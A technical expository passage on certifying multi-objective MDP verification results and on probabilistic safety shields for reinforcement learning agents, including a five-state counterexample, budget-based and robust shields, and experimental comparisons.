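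The first experiment measured the extra time needed to certify a list of MECs on 167 models from a standard benchmark collection. For about 88% of the models, the certificate added less than 25% to the running time of Storm's ordinary MEC algorithm. It almost doubled the time or caused a time-out for some models, which had many MECs or more than 15 million states.

The second experiment covered 165 multi-objective queries. Certification at most doubled the running time for many of them, but a few took much longer. The time certification takes depends on the MECs of the product, and therefore on the automata as well as the model. Without certification, the tool was at least as fast as PRISM on 72 queries and slower on 58, so the baseline for this comparison was not unusually slow.

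The third experiment was a search for smallest subsystems in Markov chains, which have no scheduler to choose. It used the token ring with seven processes and the requirement about the number of tokens k steps before the ring becomes stable. Deterministic automata for this requirement grow exponentially with k. An unambiguous automaton can guess when the k steps begin, provided that at most one guess succeeds for any run, and its size grows only linearly with k. For k = 12, it had 14 states, while the deterministic automaton had 4,098.

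Baier and colleagues tried every k from 3 to 14. The method with unambiguous automata finished nine of the twelve searches in time, compared with three for the method with deterministic automata. For k = 13, the translation program returned an unambiguous automaton with 6,146 states after failing to find a small one.

### Rounding errors

An answer can be right even if its certificate fails the check. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the robot cannot deliver with probability above 0.81. In the original model, the values must satisfy x(dock) ≥ x(patrol) and x(patrol) ≥ x(dock), so they are equal. If rounding produces 0.8000001 at the dock and 0.8000002 at the patrol point, the first inequality fails, although both numbers are close to the true value and well below 0.81.

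A failed check therefore leaves the answer unproved, but not necessarily wrong. A checker that calculates with exact fractions cannot accept a wrong answer, because any numbers that satisfy the inequalities are a proof, however they were found. So a verifier can search for a certificate with fast, rounded arithmetic and leave the exact arithmetic to the checker.

This works best when the demands are not too close to the Pareto curve. To refute the robot's delivery demand of 0.5, a verifier can use any safety weight between 3 and 5, so a rounded weight of 3.98 works. For a demand of 0.4001, the weight must lie between 3.999 and 4.001. For the original demands, which lie exactly on the curve, the only valid certificate for yes is d = s = ½, and any rounding error in either count makes it invalid. The 2025 tool of Baier and colleagues avoids the problem by using exact arithmetic throughout,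 and all the certificates it computed passed an exact check.

### Checkers with a machine-checked proof

A checker can have bugs too, but it is much simpler than a verifier, so it is a better candidate for a formal proof of correctness. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound and provide a formally verified checker for them. They also extended Storm to produce the certificates and used them to formally certify, for the first time, the reference results in the standard benchmark collection.

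Their fixed-point certificates bound the best probability or expected reward in every state, for one objective at a time. An upper bound on a probability passes the check if an update increases none of the values, which is the same test that optimistic value iteration uses.

A lower bound needs more than the reverse test. The false value 1 at the robot's dock and patrol point would pass that test, because updates never change it. The certificate must also describe a strategy and prove that, from every state with a positive value, the strategy has a positive chance of reaching the target. The strategy for the false value 1 is to patrol for ever, which never delivers. For the correct value 0.8, the strategy is *go* and then *deliver*. Ranks of 2 for the dock and 1 for the patrol point prove that this strategy can reach the target.

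Floating-point errors usually break these inequalities as well. Baier and colleagues explain that the tool for fixed-point certificates searches with floating-point numbers but reduces the problem by rounding in the safe direction and smoothing the results.

Farkas certificates normally prove a bound only for the initial state, but Baier and colleagues adapt them to cover every state by letting one unit of flow start in each. The difference between the sum of the values and the flow into the target then bounds the error in every state. For the robot, suppose the values are 0.81 at both places, which add up to 1.62. If both units of flow go to *deliver*, 2 · 0.8 = 1.6 reaches the target. The difference is 0.02, so the true probability at each place is between 0.79 and 0.81.

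On 72 queries about a single target, exact policy iteration produced fixed-point certificates faster than Baier and colleagues' tool produced Farkas certificates, which also require the visit counts. But fixed-point certificates do not cover several constraints at once, so the verified checker cannot confirm that one scheduler satisfies them all.

Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich verified a MEC algorithm itself in Isabelle/HOL instead of certifying its output. Their program needs no certificate because the proof covers every list of MECs it can return, but a new algorithm needs a new proof. A checker for MEC certificates accepts correct lists from any algorithm, including fast, unverified ones, but it has to run again for every model.

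### What the checker takes for granted

The checker compares the certificate with a model and a query, but it does not check whether either is correct. If the robot's designer put the risk of a crash at 0.2 and the true probability is 0.3, the certificate d = s = ½ still passes. The real robot would deliver with probability 0.35 and avoid a crash with probability 0.85, missing both demands.

The certificates for recurring requirements start from the automata, so checking them would not reveal earlier errors. A program may have translated a temporal-logic formula into the wrong automaton, or the designer may have written a formula that does not express the intended requirement.

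## Shielding an agent with a risk limit: a five-state counterexample

A verifier that solves a multi-objective query chooses the scheduler, but a learning agent finds its own by trial and error and may keep changing it. An engineer who deploys such an agent can put a shield between it and the system. At each step, the shield either passes on the agent's action or replaces it with a safer one. The shield must keep the risk within a limit for every agent, and it observes only the current run.

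*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function of the agent's next choice, which is a probability distribution over actions, and the history, which includes the distributions the agent used at earlier steps. The shield outputs the distribution that determines the next action. The earlier distributions matter because an agent that chose a dangerous action with probability 0.01 has used up less of the risk limit than one that chose it with certainty. Neither input shows what the agent would have done if the random outcomes had been different.

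Let ν be the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching a bad state. A shield is safe if every scheduler stays within ν after the shield's corrections. It is fully permissive if it never changes a scheduler that already stays within ν.

### When nothing bad may ever happen

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the case ν = 0. One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second and, while the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6.

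To compute such a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues set up a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any response that a coarse model of the system permits. The model has to list the possible responses but not their probabilities. The winning region contains the states from which the agent can avoid the bad states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action exactly when every possible next state lies in this region. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

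This rule depends only on the possible next states, but it guarantees safety for the whole run. A run that starts in the winning region stays there, because every state in the region has an allowed action and no allowed action can leave the region.

In an MDP, the shield is also fully permissive. A blocked action leads with positive probability to a state from which the risk is positive under every scheduler. An agent that uses this action therefore exceeds the limit of 0, whatever it does on other runs.

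A shield can act before the agent, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after the agent, by replacing unsafe actions. The second arrangement also works for an agent that was trained without the shield. If the shield is present during training, the training can penalize the agent for each action the shield replaces. The agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place.

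When the risk limit is positive, the classical shield is too strict. It blocks an action that causes a crash with probability one in a billion, even if the designer accepts a risk of 0.1. In some systems no scheduler can avoid all risk, so the winning region does not contain the initial state.

### The least possible risk

Shields for positive limits start from the least risk V_min(s), the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any scheduler can achieve from s. It is 1 in bad states, and elsewhere it satisfies

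V_min(s) = minₐ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · V_min(t).

The least risk is 0 inside any end component without a bad state. From any other state, it is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching such a component without entering a bad state first.

Loops can give these equations false solutions, as they did for the patrol robot's delivery probability. The robot's least risk of a crash is 0, but the equations also hold when the dock and the patrol point share any value up to 0.2, so upper bounds from value iteration stop decreasing at 0.2. The MEC quotient again removes the false solutions.

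The safest actions in a state are those that attain the minimum. An agent that uses only these actions achieves the least risk. The expected value of V_min then stays the same from step to step, and the probability of having reached a bad state never exceeds it. When the shields of Heck and colleagues reject a choice, they fall back on the safest actions by removing all other actions from the agent's distribution and rescaling what remains. If nothing remains, they pick uniformly among the safest actions.

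### Why a limit on each step is not enough

A δ-shield, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), compares each action with the safest one. Let Q(s, a) be the risk if the agent plays a in s and then always uses the safest actions. The shield allows a if

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V_min(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

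The value Q(s, a) is calculated as if the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on, but the shield does not force it to be. In the first example of Heck and colleagues, a run passes through three states in order. In each of the first two, the agent can *rush*, which reaches a bad state with probability 0.1, or *wait*, which has no immediate risk. The third state leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The total risk is 0.1 if the agent never rushes, 0.19 if it rushes once, and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if it rushes twice.

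Suppose the limit is 0.2, so the agent may rush once. In both states, the least risk is 0.1 and rushing raises it to 0.19. No δ-shield allows exactly one rush. If δ is at most 10/19 (about 0.53), the shield allows the agent to rush both times and break the limit, and if δ is higher, it never allows the agent to rush.

The excess is much larger in a longer chain. With twenty states where the agent can rush, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows rushing every time, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9²¹, about 0.89.

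Where the least risk is 0, the rule is too strict instead, because any positive δ blocks every action with a positive Q(s, a), however small. An additive version limits the difference between the two risks rather than their ratio. This avoids the problem, but small differences can still add up over many steps.

A shield with memory can handle the three-state example by blocking the second rush after the first. In the five-state example, however, no shield is both safe and fully permissive, even if it uses the whole history.

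### The counterexample

Heck and colleagues prove that no such shield exists for the following five-state model. The start state leads to *left* or *right* with probability 1/2 each. In each of these, the agent can choose a safe action, which ends the run in a good state, or a fatal action, which ends it in a bad state. The risk limit is 0.5.

| Action in *left* | Action in *right* | Total risk |
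|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 |
| fatal | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 |
| fatal | fatal | 1 |

Suppose a shield is both safe and fully permissive, and consider a run that reaches *left*, where the agent proposes the fatal action. The agent might be one that would have played safe in *right*, as in the second row. The shield must not change that scheduler, so it has to let the action pass. An agent that plays the fatal action in both states produces the same history and proposal in *left*, so the shield must let its action pass too. By the same argument, the shield must let the fatal action pass in *right*. The shield therefore leaves the scheduler in the last row unchanged, and that scheduler reaches the bad state with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that the shield is safe.

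The argument applies to every shield that is a function of the history, so more memory or computing time cannot help. Randomising does not help either. A shield that replaced half of all fatal actions would keep the reckless agent's risk at 0.5, but it would also interfere with the two agents that needed no correction.

Adding a random first step produces the same conflict for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.1, suppose this step leads to the five-state model with probability 0.1, to a bad state with probability 0.05, and otherwise to a good state. If r is the risk within the five-state model, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.1r, which is at most 0.1 exactly when r is at most 0.5.

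Let p and q be the probabilities that the agent plays the fatal action in *left* and in *right*. The total risk is (p + q)/2, so the safe schedulers are the points of the unit square with p + q ≤ 1, which form a triangle. A shield must restrict p independently of q, and q independently of p. If it sets an upper bound on each, the schedulers it allows form a rectangle, which must leave out some safe schedulers or include some unsafe ones. The visit-count program avoids this problem because it chooses p and q together.

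The conflict would also disappear if the agent revealed its plans for both branches in advance. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires something similar, since its agent picks safety levels for the possible next states along with each action.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that observes only one run has to assume how the agent would have acted in the others. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have taken the safest possible actions in those runs, while the pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest.

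Let sₖ be the state after k steps, dₖ₊₁ the agent's choice there, and Pr(hₖ) the probability of the history up to that point under the agent's earlier choices. Let V_max(s) be the highest risk that any scheduler can cause from s. Q_min(s, d) is the risk of playing d in s and then the safest actions, and Q_max(s, d) is the risk of playing d and then the most dangerous ones. After t steps, the optimistic shield computes the extra risk the agent has taken,

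R = Σₖ₌₀..ₜ Pr(hₖ) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V_min(sₖ)),

and allows the new choice if R ≤ ν − V_min(s₀). The pessimistic shield computes how much risk the agent has avoided,

S = Σₖ₌₀..ₜ Pr(hₖ) · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ₊₁)),

and allows the choice if S ≥ V_max(s₀) − ν. Both shields can keep a running total, so each step needs little computation.

In the three-state example with limit 0.2, the optimistic shield allows an extra risk of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the agent rushes in the first state, R is 0.09, so the shield allows it. The agent reaches the second state with probability 0.9, so a second rush would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081 and bring R to 0.171. The shield blocks this rush because R would exceed 0.1, and the total risk stays at 0.19.

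The pessimistic shield requires S to be at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. Rushing in the first state avoids no risk, so the shield makes the agent wait there. Waiting lowers the highest possible risk from 0.271 to 0.19, which gives S = 0.081, and the agent may then rush in the second state. A coin toss between the two actions in the first state gives R = 0.045, which the optimistic shield accepts, but S = 0.0405, which is too low for the pessimistic one.

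The optimistic shield is fully permissive. A scheduler's extra risk over the safest scheduler is the sum of non-negative contributions from all its histories, and a single run includes only some of them. So a scheduler within the limit never uses up the allowance on any run.

However, different runs can each use the whole allowance. In the five-state model, a fatal action in either place gives R = 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, exactly the allowance, so the shield allows both and the total risk is 1. If a model had a hundred equally likely branches, each with a fatal action, the shield would allow every fatal action even under a limit of 0.01.

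The pessimistic shield is safe because S never exceeds V_max(s₀) minus the agent's true risk. Once S reaches V_max(s₀) − ν, the agent's risk is therefore at most ν. Until then, the shield permits only the safest actions. In the five-state model, it requires S to be at least 0.5, but S reaches only 0.5 · (1 − p) if the agent plays the fatal action in *left* with probability p. The shield therefore blocks every choice that gives a fatal action positive probability. For ν = 0, both shields coincide with the classical one.

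### Saturated shields

Between these extremes are safe shields that would become unsafe if they allowed any further scheduler. Heck and colleagues call them saturated. In the five-state model, each number c between 0 and 1 gives one such shield, which allows exactly the choices with p ≤ c in *left* and q ≤ 1 − c in *right*. In the picture, these shields are the rectangles whose outer corner lies on the sloping side of the triangle.

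None of these shields is more permissive than the others, since raising c admits some schedulers and excludes others. With c = 1, the agent may do anything in *left* and must play safe in *right*. The designer has to choose a value of c, and the safety limit gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield for every limit that some scheduler can meet. A model with loops has infinitely many histories, so the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and does not construct the shield.

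### Building a shield from what the agent does

To get a shield they can compute, Heck and colleagues use the agent's behaviour to determine which choices to allow. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's histories and choices, adding each choice, together with the earlier choices that led to it, if the enlarged shield is still safe.

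The safety check computes the risk of the worst scheduler that the shield would allow. For each history h, let

V(h) = max(V_min(s), Q(h, d) for every allowed d recorded at h),

where s is the last state of h and Q(h, d) is the expected value of V one step later. The log is finite, so the calculation can start at its longest histories and work backwards. The shield is safe exactly when V at the initial state is at most ν.

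In the five-state model, suppose the log lists the fatal action in *left* first. Adding it gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, so the shield allows it. Adding the fatal action in *right* would then raise the worst-case risk to 1, so the construction rejects it. If the log had listed the two in the opposite order, the construction would have kept the action in *right* and rejected the one in *left*. The order matters in larger models too, because an unimportant choice added early can use up the risk needed for a more useful one later.

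For every finite log, some saturated shield makes the same decisions on all the choices in the log. The construction therefore rejects a choice only if it conflicts with choices it has already accepted.

An online shield builds its log while the agent runs. It blocks a new risky choice the first time, checks it after the episode, and may allow it from the next episode on. Every episode uses a fixed, safe shield, so the limit holds from the start. The limit applies to each episode separately, so with a limit of 0.05, an agent may reach a bad state in 50 of 1,000 episodes on average.

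The shield waits until the end of the episode to update because updating at once would be unsafe. If the run reached *left*, the shield would check the fatal action there, find a worst-case risk of 0.5 and allow it. If the run reached *right* instead, the shield would start from the same empty log and allow the fatal action there too, so it would leave the reckless agent unchanged.

### How much the shields allow in practice

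Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a corridor with slippery cells and a pit (15 states), a power-management model (797 states), and two drone-delivery models (1,859 and about 87,000 states). A greedy agent pursued reward without regard to safety, a timid one had learned to prefer safe choices, and a third picked actions uniformly at random. Each episode had 50 steps, and the offline shields used logs of one million steps.

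The table shows a selection of the results. Each entry gives the risk with the shield, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The last column is for an offline shield that looks only at the current state.

| Model, agent | Risk without shield | Limit | Classical | Additive δ | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% | 0, 2% |
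| Power, greedy | 0.479 | 0.05 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% | 0.044, 84% |
| Power, random | 0.131 | 0.05 | 0, 80% | 0.131, 100% | 0.005, 83% | 0.006, 84% | 0.037, 99% |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% | 0.054, 24% |
| Small drone, random | 0.962 | 0.2 | 0, 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0, 72% | 0, 72% | 0.027, 81% |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.912 | 0.2 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% | 0, 16% |

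The constructed shields were usually the most permissive of those that stayed within the risk limit. The online version performed similarly to the offline one, so an engineer does not need to collect logs before deployment. The additive δ-shield often either blocked as much as the classical shield or blocked nothing. On the large drone model it stayed within the limit while allowing more than the safe shields, but an engineer could not have relied on this.

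For the random agent on the small drone model, using a million logged steps gave no improvement over the classical shield. The memoryless shield did better there, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a long history. The memoryless shield can apply what it has learned about a state whenever the agent returns to that state.

The optimistic shield offered little protection. For the random agent on the large drone model, it left a risk of about 0.78 when the limit was 0.01. The pessimistic shield allowed about as much as the classical one in every test.

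The shields were fast enough to use during simulation. On the small drone model, the classical shield handled about 2,700 queries per second and the online shield about 700, including simulation time. The constructed shields used less than 500 MB of additional memory. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps.

In all four models, some scheduler avoids the bad states with certainty. The original δ-shield therefore behaves exactly like the classical shield, and the tests do not show how it performs when some risk is unavoidable. They also measure how many actions the shield allows, not how much reward the agent loses, although blocking one crucial action could reduce the reward more than blocking many unimportant ones.

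### Permissive controllers

Researchers studied controllers that leave some choices open before they built shields for positive limits. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), Dräger, Forejt and colleagues compute a multi-strategy, which gives each state a set of allowed actions. Every scheduler that picks only allowed actions must satisfy the requirement. Such a controller can adapt if one of its actions becomes unavailable while it runs.

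In one example, a robot should reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. The best scheduler needs 3.5 moves on average. A multi-strategy that forbids one detour can let the robot choose between two routes at the start and still guarantee the limit of 5. If the limit is 16 moves, the multi-strategy can allow the detour as well.

The designer assigns a penalty for forbidding each action, and the program looks for the multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. In the five-state model, the safety limit leaves open which of two actions to forbid, and a higher penalty for forbidding the fatal action in *left* would make the program allow that action and forbid the other.

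Finding the best multi-strategy is NP-hard. Dräger and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, and the solver can stop early and return a valid but less permissive multi-strategy. When the requirement is to collect at least a certain reward, loops without reward can again make false values satisfy the constraints, as the robot's patrol loop did. The program excludes these values with ranks that must decrease along steps without reward.

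*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) uses permissive controllers to make learning safe. It assumes the engineer knows the transition probabilities but not the costs, such as the fuel a robot burns on different surfaces. Multi-objective model checking needs the costs as input, so it cannot find the lowest-cost safe scheduler in advance. Instead, the method computes a safe set of allowed actions and lets the agent learn the costs within it. It repeats this with new sets until it finds a scheduler that has a low enough cost or is provably optimal.

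One of their examples has the same kind of conflict as the five-state model. Two actions in different states are each acceptable under a risk limit of 0.3, but together they cause a risk of 0.36, so a permissive controller without memory has to forbid one of them.

The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues describe a chain of n states that leads to a bad state. In each state of the chain, one action moves on with certainty, and another moves on with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the chain for good. They set the limit so that choosing the certain action in any n/2 states exceeds it. With n = 20, a complete list of conflicts would have to include 184,756 different sets of ten moves.

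Their method therefore looks for one safe set at a time. It assigns a value x(s) to each state, with x = 1 in bad states, x(s₀) at most the limit, and

x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for every allowed action a in s.

These values prove that no scheduler in the set exceeds the limit, much as the values in a Farkas certificate bound the score of every scheduler.

In a 625-state model where a robot must avoid a randomly moving janitor, the first set already contained a scheduler with the lowest possible cost, 88.6. In a 1,495-state model of an explorer, the best cost after seven sets was 78.2, while the optimum was 72.9. The experiments also showed a weakness in counting allowed actions, since a solver can score well by choosing a controller that reaches few states and allowing every action in the states it never reaches.

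Heck and colleagues note that, for deterministic schedulers, a memoryless shield that lists the allowed actions is essentially the same as a permissive controller. Permissive synthesis finds one by optimising a score over the whole model, which is NP-hard, while shield construction starts from a particular agent's choices and allows as many of them as possible.

### Shields and certificates

A certificate for a multi-objective query proves either that a particular scheduler meets all the constraints or that no scheduler does. A shield describes a set of schedulers and guarantees only that each one is safe.

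Suppose that each fatal action in the five-state model completes a job before the run ends in the bad state. The designer wants the job in *left* done with probability at least 0.2, the job in *right* with probability at least 0.3, and a risk of at most 0.5. The first two demands require p ≥ 0.4 and q ≥ 0.6, and the third requires p + q ≤ 1. The only solution is p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, and its visit counts certify that all three demands hold. If the designer raised the second demand to 0.31, a certificate could prove that no scheduler meets all three.

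The saturated shield with c = 0.4 allows this scheduler. Because it enforces only the risk limit, it also allows an agent that never does either job. With any other c, the shield is just as safe but changes the only scheduler that meets all the demands. A designer who picks a shield without considering the other demands may therefore make them unachievable.

A designer can combine the two methods by first solving the multi-objective query and then starting the shield's construction with the resulting scheduler's choices. These choices cannot break the limit, because the worst scheduler the shield then allows is the one the verifier has already checked. The shield can then add other actions the agent chooses, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. Both steps need the true transition probabilities, which an engineer may have to estimate from data.

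## Reinforcement learning when the probabilities are unknown: learned and robust shields

Suppose the patrol robot's designer has a map of the building but doesn't know how often deliveries fail. The robot earns a reward of 1 for a successful delivery and must keep its probability of crashing at or below 0.1. A delivery attempt still succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a crash with probability 0.2, but the designer can learn these probabilities only from delivery attempts, some of which end in a crash.

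This problem arises whenever a reinforcement learning agent trains outside a simulator, because the risk limit should hold during training as well as for the finished policy.

### Constrained MDPs

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually state such problems as constrained MDPs. Each action has a reward and a cost, and the agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

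A risk limit is a special case of a limit on expected total cost. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give each action a cost equal to the probability that it leads directly to a bad state, and set the cost to zero once a run has reached one. A run can reach a bad state for the first time only once, so the expected total cost is the probability of ever reaching one.

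If the probabilities are known, a linear program solves the problem. Its variables are called occupancy measures. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines qₕ(s, a) as the expected number of times a policy uses action a in state s at step h. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the equations that these numbers satisfy:

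Σₐ q₁(s, a) = α(s),

Σₐ qₕ(s, a) = Σ₍ᵤ,ᵦ₎ qₕ₋₁(u, b) · P(u, b, s) for each later step h.

Now let y(s, a) be the sum of qₕ(s, a) over all steps. If these sums are finite, adding up the equations gives

Σₐ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ₍ᵤ,ᵦ₎ y(u, b) · P(u, b, s),

which is the balance equation of the visit-count program. The occupancy measure is therefore the expected visit count, divided up by time step. In both programs, dividing each count by the total for its state gives the policy.

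Reinforcement learning often discounts later steps to keep the sums of rewards and costs finite. But discounting in a safety limit gives late accidents little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash after 500 steps has less than 0.7% of the weight of an immediate crash. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore discounts the reward but not the risk. When the reward and the risk have different discount factors, an optimal memoryless policy may not exist.

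*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an occupancy measure that also records the next state. Its entries θ(s, a, t) determine the transition probabilities as well as the policy, because P(s, a, t) is θ(s, a, t) divided by the sum of θ(s, a, t′) over all next states t′. A bound such as P(s, a, t) ≤ 0.3 is then a linear inequality in θ, so a program can search over policies and plausible models together. But if the program can choose the most favourable model, its policy may break the limit in the real system.

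### Why a penalty does not keep training safe

A common way to train an agent under a cost limit is to turn the limit into a penalty. In Lagrangian training, the agent maximises

reward − λ · (cost − d),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the cost was above d and lowers it if the cost was below.

For the robot, a delivery attempt is worth 0.8 − 0.2λ. The best policy is to attempt a delivery at once if λ is below 4 and to patrol forever if it is above 4. Suppose λ starts at 0 and each round adds the crash probability minus 0.1. It then takes 40 rounds to reach 4, and in each of them the robot crashes with probability 0.2, twice the limit. After that, training alternates between the two policies. Averaged over these later rounds, the robot delivers with probability 0.4 and crashes with probability 0.1, which is the best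 the limit permits, but each policy on its own either exceeds the crash limit or never delivers.

A higher starting price would make the robot patrol at first, but the price would fall until the same alternation began. The critical price of 4 is also the ratio of the safety weight to the delivery weight in the robot's certificate. Finding it in advance requires the probabilities, which the designer doesn't know.

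*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that, because of this oscillation, the individual policies need not come close to meeting the limit, even when their errors cancel on average. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains that the oscillation occurs mostly under limits of intermediate strictness, because the cost dominates training throughout when the limit is very strict and the reward does when it is very loose.

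Some newer methods damp the oscillation, so the last policy is close to optimal and meets the limit. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) compares two such methods with older ones. One older method still violated its constraint at the end because it oscillated, and another avoided oscillation but earned far less reward than possible. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the last policy converges for any number of constraints when the algorithm can compute exact values.

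These results concern the end of training, so earlier policies may still be unsafe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) reduces violations during training by using a stricter limit. The extra margins cancel the dominant error terms, so the total violation over all episodes stays bounded with high probability. A shield is meant to prevent violations from the first episode onward.

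### A risk budget in the state

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the engineer knows all the transition probabilities that matter for safety, so the agent only has to learn how to earn reward. The shield adds a number B to each state, which is the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent is still allowed from there. B starts at the risk limit p.

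At each step, the agent picks a probability x(a) for each action a, together with a budget B(t) for each possible next state t. The shield accepts the choice if

Σₐ x(a) · Σₜ P(s, a, t) · B(t) ≤ B and B(t) ≥ β(t) for each t,

where β(t) is an upper bound on the least possible risk from t. In a bad state, β is 1.

These two conditions keep the whole run within the limit. The first prevents the expected budget from rising, so the expected budget is at most p after any number of steps. Every run that has reached a bad state has a budget of 1, and no budget is negative. The probability of having reached a bad state is therefore at most p.

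At the patrol point, the robot has a budget of 0.1. A delivery attempt needs an expected budget of 0.2, because a crash requires a budget of 1 and a success requires none, so the robot can make the attempt with probability ½. That uses the whole budget, so if the robot goes back to the dock instead, it arrives with a budget of 0 and can never attempt a delivery. The robot therefore doesn't need to remember the coin toss if it keeps track of its budget.

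The budget also avoids the impossibility theorem for shields that see only one run. In the five-state model with limit 0.5, the agent must choose budgets for *left* and *right* that sum to at most 1 before it knows which one it will reach. An agent that plays the fatal action only in *left* chooses 1 and 0, and another can choose 0.4 and 0.6.

If β is the exact least risk, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy. If β is an approximation, the best shielded policy's reward approaches that optimum as the approximation gets more accurate, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

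For the patrol robot, the engineer has to merge the loop before computing β. Otherwise value iteration from above stays at 0.2, as before. That value exceeds the limit of 0.1, so no shield can start from it. This difficulty did not arise in the published experiments because their models had only trivial end components.

These experiments used a standard learning algorithm, PPO, in six environments with 81 to about 100,000 states and risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing. In the four grid worlds, it reached or almost reached the highest possible reward of 1. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and another constrained method, CPO, appeared to learn the safety constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every environment. The shield slowed learning most when the shortest route to the goal led through lava.

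### ProSh: a budget without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the budget to agents that have no model. Its method, ProSh, limits expected discounted cost. It learns a critic, a function that estimates the lowest cost the agent can still achieve after each action.

The agent proposes a distribution over actions and a cost budget for each. If the expected budget is too high, the shield mixes in the safest action according to the critic's estimates. Suppose these estimates are correct and the robot proposes an immediate delivery attempt. Without discounting, the attempt needs a budget of 0.2, patrolling needs none, and the robot has 0.1. So with probability ½, the shield replaces the attempt with patrolling.

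Without transition probabilities, ProSh cannot check whether different budgets for different next states average to the right value, so it gives every next state the same surplus above its estimated minimum cost. In the five-state model, *left* and *right* both get 0.5. If the fatal action in *left* earned a reward of 1 and no other action earned any, the best safe policy would earn 0.5, but a policy under ProSh could earn at most 0.25. ProSh's optimality theorem therefore covers only deterministic environments.

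The safety guarantee depends on the critic's largest error Δ. The expected cost is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the excess can be as large as 2. That may be tolerable when the cost limit is 10, but it is useless for a limit on a probability. The bound holds throughout training, but Δ may be large at first and the engineer does not know it.

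The experiments covered six simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each and cost limits of 10 or 5. In the task of making a two-legged "half cheetah" run fast, ProSh always stayed below the limit and earned more reward than the three methods that learn only from their current policy's data. In the two circling tasks, it stayed below the limit after the first few steps. In a task where a simple robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit, but Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli still classify it as unsafe. The only method they considered safe on that task, PPO-Saute, earned almost no reward.

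### Probabilities known only within a range

A designer who can collect samples can estimate each transition probability and how far off the estimate may be. Suppose 20 of 100 test deliveries end in a crash. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute confidence intervals, gives a 95% interval of about 0.127 to 0.292 for the crash probability. A robust shield uses the upper end, so it lets the robot attempt a delivery with probability at most 0.1/0.292, or about 0.34. With 2,000 crashes in 10,000 tests, the upper end falls to about 0.208 and the permitted probability rises to 0.48.

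Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues apply this idea to a whole MDP. A robust MDP gives each state-action pair a set of possible distributions over next states, and we can imagine an adversary picking one from the set at every step. The shield uses the same budgets as before, but the expected next budget must not exceed the current one under any distribution in the set.

They prove that this shield is sound and optimal for the robust MDP:

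- *Sound* means that every policy the shield permits keeps within the risk limit, whatever the adversary picks.
- *Optimal* means that, for every policy that is safe against all adversaries, the shield permits one that earns at least as much reward, up to a small loss ε.

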